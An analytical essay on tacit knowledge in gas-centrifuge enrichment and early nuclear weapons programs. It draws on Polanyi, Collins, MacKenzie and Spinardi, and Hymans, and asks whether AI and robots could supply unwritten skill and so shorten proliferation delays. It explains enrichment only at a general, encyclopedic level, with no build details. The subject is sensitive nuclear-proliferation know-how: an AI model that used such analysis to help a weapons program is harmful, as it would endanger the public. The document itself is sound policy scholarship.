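# Tacit knowledge in uranium centrifuge programs, and whether AI and robots could acquire it

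## What gas centrifuges do and what tacit knowledge is

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to slightly separate its lighter and heavier forms. Power companies rely on centrifuges for reactor fuel, and Pakistan used them to make the material for its first nuclear bomb. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can write down. People gain it through practice or from someone who already has it.

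One argument for why nuclear weapons have spread slowly is that building and running gas centrifuges takes tacit knowledge. According to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Iran got its first centrifuge blueprints and parts in 1987 and first tested a complete group of linked machines in 2006. A diplomatic suspension explains some of that gap, but many analysts attribute a good part of such delays to skill that blueprints do not convey. If they are right, artificial intelligence that could gain this skill by working through robots, without a human teacher, might shorten the delays.

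### Why enriched uranium is hard to get

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice uranium-235 or plutonium-239, whose atoms split when slow neutrons strike them and can sustain a chain reaction. Wood and colleagues call producing this material the most difficult step in building a bomb, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) likewise calls a shortage of usable material the main constraint. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, faced this shortage early. According to the historian Michael Aaron Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design because the project could not have produced enough uranium-235 for another such bomb before January 1946.

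Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Uranium Enrichment*. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, whose atoms have three more neutrons. Most power reactors need 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons-grade material typically has 90% or more. Raising the share is called enrichment. It relies on a mass difference of a little over 1%, because the two isotopes (forms of one element that differ in weight) behave identically in chemical reactions. The plutonium route avoids this problem because plutonium and uranium are different elements, which standard chemistry can separate, but it requires a reactor and heavily shielded buildings for handling the spent fuel.

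The centrifuge exploits that 1%. Operators combine the uranium with fluorine to make a gas, which they feed into a spinning tube called the rotor. The spinning presses the gas outward, and the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall slightly more than the lighter ones do. *How a Centrifuge Works*, by Oelrich and Barzashka, explains that a heavy molecule spends slightly more of its time near the wall and a light one slightly more near the middle. Gas circulating along the tube increases this separation, so the gas leaving one end contains slightly more uranium-235 than the gas that came in, and the gas leaving the other end contains slightly less.

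A single centrifuge handles very little gas and enriches it only slightly, so engineers connect many of them into a cascade. Machines connected in parallel form a stage and share the flow. The enriched gas from each stage feeds the next one up, while the depleted gas goes back a stage for another pass. A cascade that supplies one large reactor may take several thousand centrifuges.

Specialists measure the output of a machine or plant in units of separative work, which reflect both how much uranium it processes and how much it enriches one stream and depletes the other. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, the amount of material shrinks as enrichment proceeds, so going from reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium takes relatively little extra work. The same machines can do both jobs. Oelrich and Barzashka estimate that a plant big enough for one commercial reactor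 could make the uranium for about ten bombs a year, while Wood and colleagues estimate dozens. The world can't easily give up centrifuges, because every enrichment plant now operating uses them and they need about a fiftieth of the electricity that the older method, gaseous diffusion, consumed.

### Where skill comes in

This information is easy to look up, but making a rotor that survives is difficult. At such speeds, slightly too much weight on one side can unbalance the rotor and cause a crash, a mechanical failure that usually destroys the spinning centrifuge.

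In April 2006, Gholam-Reza Aghazadeh, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said on television that Iran's early centrifuges often malfunctioned and that his engineers had no books to consult about the cause. According to a translation by MEMRI, a group that translates Middle Eastern media, he said that after considerable effort they noticed that the people assembling the centrifuges worked with bare hands. A trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a rotor, and an unbalanced rotor turned "to powder". In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) uses the episode to show that Iran had the materials and plenty of information but still lacked something it needed. She thinks Iran lost a number of machines and probably some weeks as a result. Aghazadeh was celebrating a national success and had reason to play up the obstacles, so the story is better as an illustration than as a measure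 of how much missing skill slowed Iran down.

Running thousands of machines together takes another kind of skill. Centrifuges are meant to spin continuously for about 25 years, and operators cannot simply slow them or switch them off when demand falls. Some will fail in that time. Mike Peers, chief nuclear officer at the Capenhurst site of Urenco, the British-Dutch-German enrichment company, told Nuclear Engineering International that his staff can leave a failed machine in place while the plant keeps running, and replace machines once enough of them have failed. Failures are most likely at the start and end of a centrifuge's life, and Urenco sees almost none in between. Its oldest Capenhurst machines, which the company expected to last ten years, ran from 1982 to 2016.

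Peers says "there is no substitute for experience" in keeping up such performance. He speaks for a company that sells reliability, and the performance is partly due to better designs, which come from a separate manufacturer. But a newcomer has to deal with the early failures while both its machines and its operators are new.

### Polanyi's definition

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-20th-century Britain. The best-known statement of the idea is his starting point in *The Tacit Dimension*, that "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis, Polanyi had a political reason to care about it, because he feared that governments would try to plan science and held that researchers' most important knowledge was too personal for any state to possess. The idea has remained in use long after that dispute.

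*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives a fuller account, which begins with cyclists and swimmers. A cyclist must in some sense know how to coordinate their muscles, since they stay upright every time, but they cannot say what the movements are and may have an entirely wrong theory of them. Polanyi's explanation is that the cyclist attends to the ride and only relies on the movements. Switching attention to the movements spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

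Polanyi argues that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. In his account, instructions succeed only through the pupil's own intelligent effort to carry them out, and a pupil who manages it has discovered something the teacher could not say. Breaking a skill into its component movements can help with training, but a learner who has mastered every component must still learn how to combine them. On this view, a manual is always incomplete, and how much a reader learns from it depends on what that reader can already do.

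Polanyi applied the idea to recognition as well as physical skill. Doctors learn to recognize diseases, and taxonomists to recognize insects, through long practice under guidance, but neither can fully say which features they use. Another of his examples is Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed nuclear weapon plans to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, and recognized the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

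### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins began studying tacit knowledge in the early 1970s, when he examined how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. He later concluded that Polanyi's phrase, and his own early work, had conflated several things. *Bicycling on the Moon* (Collins 2007) describes two kinds of tacit knowledge. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins 2010) describes three, distinguished by the obstacle to putting each into words.

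Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that happens not to have been passed on. For example, a cook may share a recipe without mentioning that her oven runs hot, because it doesn't occur to her that anyone would need to be told. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls this "mismatched saliences" and finds no deep reason why the knowledge goes unshared. Iran's trouble with bare hands belongs in this category because, once the engineers had found the cause, they could pass it on in one sentence.

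Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Such skills are hard to perform from written rules because of the way human bodies and brains work. Collins illustrates this with cycling on the Moon, where weak gravity makes a bicycle topple slowly and a rider might have time to follow written rules for staying up. On Earth, a bicycle falls too quickly for anyone to apply the rules, though they may be just as correct.

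Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it by living or working among its members. Examples include the rules of a living language and knowing how to ride a bicycle through traffic, which depends on how drivers and pedestrians in that place expect one another to behave. Collins also gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable depends on the standards of the people who eat bread.

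Most real skills, including the baker's, combine all three kinds of tacit knowledge, and there is no reason to think a centrifuge technician's is different. The distinction still matters for what machines might acquire. Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that collective knowledge will remain tacit "as far as we can foresee", which he says is not a prophecy. He also denies that machines *know* anything, because they do not share human social life. But he grants that they can do things, and that ability is what matters for the spread of weapons.

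By his account, all three kinds look alike to the person who lacks them, because the remedy in each case is contact with someone who has the knowledge. It can therefore be hard to tell from the historical record which kind a weapons program lacked. A program that made progress only after an experienced foreigner arrived may have lacked years of bodily practice, or it may equally have lacked a handful of facts that would fit on a page. In the second case, software that supplied those facts would do much of the foreigner's work.

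### Secrets, complexity and shortages

The most useful definition for judging leaked designs is one Carrigan quotes from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argued that unwritten skill limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store, copy and hand over impersonally. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can. People often stretch "tacit" to cover anything that makes a technology hard to copy, but the knowledge in a classified drawing is explicit, and whoever steals the drawing has it. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge blueprints while working for Urenco in the Netherlands, and later used the information to build an enrichment plant in Pakistan. Collins blurs the line somewhat by counting secrets as relational tacit knowledge, because an outsider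 has to get them from the people keeping them. That makes sense for a fact that exists only in someone's head, but once it is written down, an outsider can get it from a leaked copy.

Tacit knowledge is also different from complex knowledge. In the 1960s a group under the theorist Lars Onsager, working for the American centrifuge program, reduced the flow of gas inside a rotor to a single, very difficult equation and solved it. Few people can follow the solution, but it is all written down. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is tacit, yet a seven-year-old can learn it.

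Shortages are the easiest problem to mistake for missing skill, because from outside both look like a stalled program. Researchers at the University of Virginia failed to make centrifuges useful to the Manhattan Project because nobody had yet perfected reliable bearings for the speeds required, so teaching could not have helped them. According to Carrigan, Iran had everything it needed to manufacture centrifuges but kept losing them. To tell the two situations apart, an analyst has to find out what a program had in its workshops, which is often the hardest thing to learn about a secret program.

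### Codification

What counts as tacit also changes over time. Dennis's main example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. In its early days, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands", the one person on staff with the training and experience to make PCR work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a standard machine that laboratories now buy. Turning tacit knowledge into instructions, software or equipment that others can use is called codification.

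Particle accelerators followed the same pattern. The Berkeley physicists who invented the cyclotron, an early accelerator, published many papers about it in the 1930s, but other laboratories often could not build one without someone from the group. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the decade, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work. Industrial firms can now buy accelerators for making computer chips.

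Codification shifts skill to other people more than it eliminates it. A biologist with a PCR machine still needs training on that machine, as Dennis notes, and its manufacturer needs people who understand what technicians used to do by hand. The benefit goes to whoever can buy the resulting product. Commercial centrifuges have been through much of this process, and Urenco now buys its machines from Enrichment Technology Company, a joint venture with the French firm Orano. But nobody sells centrifuges on an open market. Urenco has said that even if an internationally owned enrichment center used its machines, the technology would stay closed to the other participants. A government without access to these machines has to build its own from whatever drawings and parts it can get, and it still needs technicians with golden hands.

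## The argument that unwritten skill limits the spread of nuclear weapons

A government with drawings but no experienced technicians has to train some or hire them. To conclude that this keeps nuclear weapons from spreading quickly, an analyst has to accept a chain of claims:

1. Making and running centrifuges, or building a weapon, takes skill that documents do not contain.
2. People gain that skill only through practice or from others who already have it.
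3. Practice costs time and broken machines, and it may expose a secret program.
4. Designs, money and equipment are therefore not enough.
5. Machines cannot acquire the skill much more cheaply than people can.

The last claim is a recent addition. The best-known case for the others is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The paper did not need to include the last claim, because in 1995 only people could learn a technician's job. Today someone can agree with everything MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote about human skill and still reject the conclusion.

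### Uninventing the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, were arguing against the common belief that countries could scrap their nuclear weapons but never the knowledge of how to make them. In their view, this is true only of explicit knowledge, such as textbook physics, which will last as long as libraries do. Skills fade without practice, and they disappear if the last people who have them die without training successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for about two generations, even a country with a complete archive would have to reinvent them, which might be no easier than inventing them was the first time.

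MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996), a collection of his essays. The article includes a comparison with flint tools. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the skills of Stone Age toolmakers, but they had to work them out afresh, and no one can be fully sure that their methods match the originals.

MacKenzie and Spinardi drew their evidence from the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and former weapons-laboratory staff, and the records of later national programs. They thought the evidence was strongly suggestive but not conclusive, and claimed only that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense".

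The argument needs substantial qualification. Later builders know that a bomb is possible and which general approaches have worked, so they can avoid some dead ends. Some of the relevant skill survives outside weapons programs, above all in the nuclear power industry. Nearly every well-documented program was meant to produce a modern arsenal, so the record may exaggerate how much skill a single crude weapon takes. The two sociologists conceded in a newspaper summary of their work, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. That concession applies to people who already have fissile material, so it leaves open how much skill it takes to enrich uranium.

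Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, has since widened the idea. He treats a weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons mean, which a government must work continually to maintain. Losing tacit knowledge is one of several ways such a system can break down. Ritchie doubts that disarmament can be strictly irreversible, because a state determined to rearm regardless of time, difficulty and cost could probably do so. On this account, uninvention is a matter of degree, and a country with a mature civil nuclear industry would have less to rebuild.

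### Where the premises are weak

MacKenzie and Spinardi studied weapon design, so their evidence applies to centrifuges only by analogy. Full tests of a nuclear weapon are rare and expensive, so designers have few chances to learn from them. A centrifuge builder makes the same machine many times, and each crash shows immediately that something was wrong, though not what. Centrifuge skill could therefore be as hard to write down as weapon design skill but quicker to acquire. Kemp, one of Wood's co-authors, later found that several countries had built centrifuges without much foreign help.

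The claim that skill comes only from practice or from skilled people is too strong, because a newcomer can also buy skill in codified form, as laboratories do with PCR machines. MacKenzie and Spinardi answered this objection with the case of Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had money, computers, a fairly large technical workforce and a thorough collection of published research, and it bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies. It still had no bomb after about fifteen years, which MacKenzie and Spinardi blamed largely on a shortage of skilled people. But Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which pushed the program towards uranium enrichment, generally the harder route. So although Iraq's purchases were not enough to produce a bomb, the case does not show how much of the delay came from missing skill.

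The risk of being discovered while learning is harder to judge than the time lost or the machines broken. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected that in a world of open borders and capable intelligence agencies, outsiders would notice a country relearning how to make weapons before it finished. They pointed out that American intelligence knew a good deal about South Africa's program, although it was small and covert. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) distinguishes enrichment, which usually gives off detectable emissions or needs large facilities, from the work of turning the material into a weapon, which can go on in small laboratories. By that standard, a slow learner is more likely to be caught during enrichment. But centrifuge plants are the easiest enrichment plants to hide because they need so little electricity. Slow learning probably raises the risk mainly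 by giving inspectors, defectors and foreign agencies more years to discover or reveal the program.

Even if all of these claims hold, they support the conclusion that designs, money and equipment are "not enough" only in the sense that a state with nothing else will succeed late, not that it will fail. A government that can keep practicing for ten years, despite broken machines, will have the skill by the end.

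### Show stopper or show slower

Dennis makes only the weaker claim. He expects a lack of tacit knowledge to be a "show slower" that makes an illicit program fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but does not stop it. He thinks a country will be hard to stop if it has the resources, the time and a civilian nuclear program, and makes the bomb a priority. His example is North Korea.

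The two versions lead to different policies. If missing skill stops programs, a leaked design or an illegal sale of equipment is a limited danger, and the people to watch are the few who have the skill. Disarmament also becomes more plausible, since countries could make it last by letting the skill die out. If missing skill only slows programs, governments have to detect them early and use the delay to act. Dennis suggests that interrupting the acquisition of skill could give diplomatic and economic measures a chance to work. He contrasts this with the usual methods, which target materials and machinery, such as the Israeli raid on Iraq's reactor and Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked the control systems of Iran's enrichment program. The United States has also set up programs to keep people with weapons expertise from selling it abroad, though Dennis believes that at least one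 former Soviet weapons scientist went to work for Iran despite them.

The weaker version is easier to defend, but it is vague, because "slower" could mean a delay of six months or ten years, and these call for very different responses. *Bioweapons proliferation*, a study of how well the idea of tacit knowledge works in real policymaking, found existing accounts of it inadequate for assessing threats and designing specific policies. The same problem applies to centrifuges, since an official who accepts that skill matters still does not know how long a particular program will need to acquire it.

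What AI would have to do to matter also depends on which version of the argument is right. If missing skill were an absolute barrier, AI would matter only once it could supply that skill. If missing skill only causes a delay, software that helped engineers find the cause of a failure in a week instead of a month would shorten the delay a little, even if they still had to do all the work by hand.

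### What "AI can learn tacit knowledge" means

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* lists AI among the technologies that could make weapons programs smaller and easier, partly because it may lower tacit-knowledge barriers to design and fabrication. Other specialists suspect that AI researchers have taken these barriers for granted. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2025), the AI community has discussed nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones, perhaps because progress seems to require both extensive expertise and access to classified information. A leak of that information would not supply the expertise.

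Whether AI could supply the expertise depends on which of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge is missing. Relational knowledge, the kind that people haven't passed on, looks the easiest for AI to acquire. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for using AI to share unwritten knowledge within organizations, attributes most failures to share knowledge to circumstances such as overwork and a lack of informal contact, and fewer to deliberate concealment. Software that asked people what they knew, and passed the answers to colleagues who needed them, might recover a good deal of this knowledge. But in a new centrifuge program perhaps nobody has it, so an AI system would have to find it in documents from elsewhere or work it out from the program's own failures, as Iran's engineers did when they traced failures to handling parts with bare hands.

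Documents may not contain the unwritten skill that centrifuge programs need. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that large language models, the text-trained systems behind AI chatbots, miss what experts tell each other in closed groups. Their main example is a survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard method of detecting the waves. Although the author was a physics professor and one respondent called the paper professionally done, the physicists chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and they recognized a type of crank argument against relativity. Much of what guided them came from years of talk within the field. Centrifuge engineers also work in closed groups, which secrecy laws keep more closed than any in physics, so a model trained on public text would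 probably miss a lot of what they know.

The objection is weaker against a system that learns from its own trials. Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines that master games with fixed rules could not contribute to research in fields where experts now agree on methods. They also distinguish actions people can perform by repeating the same movement, such as a salute, from actions that must change with the social setting, such as a greeting. Much centrifuge work seems closer to the first kind. Whether a rotor survives does not depend on what anyone thinks of it, so a machine could learn from the outcome without belonging to the experts' social group.

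Collins ties bodily skill to the human body, so a robot with a different body might do the same job in its own way. The robot would still need practice, though, and practicing on real centrifuges breaks some of them. AI would undercut the argument here only if robots needed far fewer attempts than people do, or could make most of them in simulation. Once a robot had learned a skill, the skill could be copied as a file, at least to similar robots, whereas a technician's skill is lost when the technician retires. Stealing such a file would begin to provide what now takes an experienced worker, and a technology that relied on these skills would be less likely to be lost when its experts died.

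Collins has long thought that machines cannot acquire collective knowledge, but he has recently softened this view. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2025) accepts that systems based on neural networks might keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet, though he finds that language models lack a moral compass and fabricate answers as fluently as they state facts. He and Thorne say that such systems come much closer than earlier AI to being embedded in human society, but are not fully embedded. At a centrifuge plant, the relevant society is the small group of people who decide which readings to worry about, whose reports to trust and when to shut something down. No amount of internet text would teach a machine how that group works, but a system that worked alongside its members for long enough might pick up some of their habits.

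Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in another sense, defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, which concerns the internal structures that explain what a system does. This may well be true, but we could not infer from it whether a robot can assemble a rotor.

### Other reasons why programs are slow

All of this matters only if programs are slow because they lack skill, and the political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks the main cause is something else. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he counted 17 states that had made a definite decision to pursue nuclear weapons. All seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched from 1970 onwards, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, though Iran's outcome was still open. Those three were South Africa, Pakistan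 and North Korea, which took 5, 18 and 29 years, an average of about 17. Three such varied cases are weak evidence that projects have become slower. The fall in the success rate is harder to dismiss, even though Hymans admits that all lists of past weapons projects are unreliable.

Missing skill alone cannot easily explain why later programs were slower. If skill did not travel between countries, each new program would have to start afresh and should take about as long as the earlier ones, or less, since most of the later states had already run a research reactor for years. Hymans attributes the slowdown to management. The early projects were mostly in states whose institutions let scientists work as professionals, while many of the later ones were under rulers who interfered, played favorites and frightened their staff. He writes that keeping centrifuge cascades spinning for months is hard,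 but that getting large numbers of people to work on such problems with passion and care is harder.

Hymans's best evidence comes from China, where politics changed during the life of one program. In *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, an interview with Keck (2012), he said that the Communist Party had largely protected China's weapons scientists until the mid-1960s. During the Cultural Revolution, politics took precedence over science, and the program deteriorated so badly that it needed about a decade after Mao's death in 1976 to recover. China still had its documents and still knew that the bomb was possible. But the political explanation overlaps with the one based on tacit knowledge, since political upheaval can also scatter skilled people and stop them from training others.

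A review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) agreed that the book's cases show good management matters, but noted that Hymans was trying to prove a far more ambitious theory. His theory also made him too relaxed about North Korea. In the 2012 interview he called its nuclear capability "measly" and thought it imprudent to assume it had a significant stock of highly enriched uranium. North Korea carried out four more nuclear tests between 2013 and 2017.

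Hymans considered the other usual explanations and gave them less weight. He set aside weak motivation by counting only states that had committed themselves to building nuclear weapons. He also pointed out that France tested a bomb within six years of deciding to build one, although several prime ministers had tried to ignore the decision. He accepted that export controls had slowed some recent programs, but observed that states often got around them. He took an unusual view of sabotage, arguing that Iran might have moved even more slowly if Israel had stopped trying to kill its scientists and threatening to bomb its facilities.

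Each explanation leads to different predictions about how a program behaves and how much AI with the missing skills would help it.

| Explanation for slow progress | Observation that would favor it | Likely help from AI with the missing skills |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tacit knowledge | Teams with the same documents and equipment advance at different speeds depending on their experience | Large |
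| Technical complexity | Experienced teams get stuck at the same steps, and a written solution speeds everyone up | Small, though AI that solved the problem itself could help a lot |
| Bad management | Progress changes with the leadership while staff and equipment stay the same | Small, unless AI replaced many of the staff |
| Weak motivation | Progress follows political orders and budgets | None |
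| Export controls | Trained staff sit waiting for particular goods and advance quickly once they arrive | Small while the goods are missing |
| Sabotage | Equipment that had worked well suddenly fails, or investigators find tampering | Small |

Real programs rarely fit just one of these explanations, and Iraq's has been used as evidence for two. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw a well-funded program that lacked skilled people. Hymans saw frightened scientists who split into factions and cared more about appearing to make progress than about making it. Both can be true, and the second may have caused the first, because engineers who hide their failures do not learn from them. Hymans also argues that well-run projects gain a lot from foreign help, while badly run ones waste it. Economists call this ability to understand, adapt and use outside technology absorptive capacity. If he is right, advice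 from AI would also help most in programs that were already competent. The best way to isolate the effect of skill would be to compare teams that work for the same government with the same documents and similar budgets, and that differ mainly in experience.

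## Evidence from nuclear weapons laboratories

The American weapons laboratories once provided something close to that comparison. In September 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, alongside Los Alamos, which had designed the first bombs. Livermore could draw on the national stock of uranium and plutonium. Staff with the right security clearances could read whatever Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had ever designed a weapon. The laboratory's core was about forty people from the University of California at Berkeley, roughly half of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates.

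Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. A third test, in April 1954, released less than a tenth of the energy the designers expected. Livermore's first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after the laboratory opened.

Livermore's failures are a weak test of documents because the laboratory had decided not to copy Los Alamos. As Dennis notes, its designers wanted weapons completely different from the existing ones and tried new materials and techniques. Los Alamos's files could not fully cover devices it had never built, and its veterans might also have failed to build them. The failures show that able physicists with a full record of earlier work misjudged how far they could depart from it, but not that a team with good documents cannot reproduce an old design. An experienced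 colleague might have warned them, but the two laboratories were on bad terms. Los Alamos handed over its papers properly, but many of its staff resented the newcomers and felt that they had taken credit for other people's work.

### Interviews and program histories

MacKenzie and Spinardi did their interviews between 1989 and 1991, nearly all with people from Los Alamos and Livermore. They sought no security clearance and asked how designers worked, not about the features of particular weapons. They also interviewed the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to value written knowledge more than the designers did.

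Physicists badly underestimated how much work it would take to develop the bomb at Los Alamos. Eugene Wigner told a friend that building it would be easy once the material for it existed. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory, thought that about six theorists could handle the theoretical problems. The first plan for the site provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000.

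MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the basic idea of the bomb was in place when the laboratory opened in 1943, and that many of the hardest problems after that were practical ones nobody had foreseen. They admit that this does not prove their case, because what physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering, which they could have looked up or hired specialists to provide. They think the historical record suggests otherwise, but the historians they relied on had not set out to answer the question. The staff of 3,000 may also have been needed only because there were so many measurements to make.

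### Attempts to copy the first bomb

The Soviet program is the best example of a team working from documents alone. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos as part of the British delegation, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. In the second half of 1945, the description reached Yuli Khariton, the physicist in charge of the Soviet design, and a few trusted colleagues. They already had their own ideas but decided that copying the American design would be safer. The first Soviet test came four years later, which was slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original.

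When Khariton requested 70 people to staff his design center, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed several times that number. Khariton later wrote that the material from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. The scientists also knew little about manufacturing, and in 1948 the program brought in General Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, to take charge of it.

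Some of this repetition would have made sense even if the documents had been complete, since a careful team would want to check stolen papers before basing a national program on them. The papers did help, by giving the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. Most importantly, the four years include the time spent building an entire nuclear industry, which no description of a bomb could have supplied.

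Britain had experienced people as well as information, since more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. When American law ended the collaboration in 1946, members of the group compiled a working manual from memory. Fuchs helped the most, because reporting the work to Moscow had given him an outstanding memory of it. Even so, Britain took five years, from 1947 to 1952, to build and test a bomb. Planners in 1944 had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 the program employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

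One reason was that the British scientists had not worked on every part of the American project, and they often knew what a finished component should be like without knowing how to make it, which looks like missing tacit knowledge. But they also had to repeat experiments because they had left their written records, including the numerical results, at Los Alamos under the agreement with the Americans. Other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff, and Britain had less money to spend on making the nuclear material. The result was not an exact copy either, partly because the team changed the design over a safety concern.

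MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates allow a rough comparison of the five earliest national programs.

| Program | Start to first test | Written help from an earlier program | Contact with experienced designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | Detailed description from Fuchs | None |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | Manual compiled from memory | Its own veterans of Los Alamos |
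| France | 1955–1960 | None known | None known |
| China | About 1955–1964 | Some papers left behind by Soviet advisers | Soviet designers who gave little away |

If a shortage of experienced people were the main constraint, Britain should have beaten the Soviet Union and France should have been well behind Britain, but neither happened. The enormous priority Stalin gave his program probably explains the first result. The French result is harder to explain, unless differences in effort and resources outweigh everything else in a sample of five. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that they cannot separate the time spent on design from the time spent producing uranium and plutonium, except at Livermore, which got its material from the national stock.

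Two other facts count against a strong version of their argument. The first test in each of these countries succeeded, which is surprising if the essential skills were so hard to acquire. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs also made the step faster than the Americans had. The sociologists themselves conclude that tacit knowledge may matter more in getting a first weapon than in improving on it.

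Pakistan might have been a clearer case. According to news reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave it the blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two. Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed Pakistan up, even though having both should have removed the usual delays. American officials told reporters much the same, and one said that a cookbook does not guarantee a cake on the first try. But nearly everything known about the transfer comes from officials and journalists, and nobody outside the program can say how hard Pakistan was trying at the time.

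### The Nth Country Experiment

An experiment that Livermore began in 1964 seems to support the opposite conclusion. The laboratory's managers wanted to know whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets, so they gave the job to young physicists who had never worked on one. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected the government's released records of this Nth Country Experiment. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists had only published sources, some unclassified technical help and time on the laboratory's computers. The project was supposed to last a year but took until the spring of 1967 and about three person-years of work. It produced a design that Livermore considered credible.

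The managers allowed Dobson and his colleagues to communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a look of surprise could have told them that they were on the right track. At the end, James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that a new nuclear power is limited by access to uranium and plutonium, not by scientific know-how. This seems right for the basic physics. By the 1960s, a few good physicists could find or work out what Los Alamos had needed some of the best in the world to discover. The three physicists had twenty years of published research to draw on, and Dobson said their big advantage was knowing that a bomb could work. But when asked whether any three physicists could have done it,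 Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American PhDs in their field.

But the experiment left out most of the work that had delayed the Soviet and British teams. The design was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, but nobody built the device, so no machinist had to make a part, find that it came out wrong and work out why. The designers assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, factories and a supply of plutonium.

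The three physicists also had an advantage in testing their ideas. According to Nautilus, they described each test in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. A real newcomer would have had to build the equipment, learn to use it and decide whether to believe the readings. The physicists instead got reliable answers from people who had spent years learning how such tests turn out, so they benefited from experience that the experiment was meant to exclude.

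The "test" in April 1967 was also hypothetical, so the final verdict was a judgment of a design on paper. Livermore's designers were well placed to make that judgment, but their predecessors had presumably thought the devices of 1953 credible as well. Frank himself still thought know-how mattered after the experiment. When he introduced the briefings on it, he said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider the transfer of understanding much more difficult.

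### Fogbank

Laboratories can also lose know-how. One example is Fogbank, a material in some American warheads. Its nature and purpose are classified, but its production history is partly public because the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, had trouble making it again. The NNSA needed Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines, but had last made it decades earlier and had since dismantled the production plant, apart from a small pilot facility.

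The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had lost knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. NNSA recognized the danger as early as 2000. It planned to build a new plant two years ahead of need, practice in the pilot facility in the meantime, and consider a substitute. It then dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. NNSA's review of an earlier warhead program had listed "we did it before so we can do it again" among the assumptions that often prove wrong.

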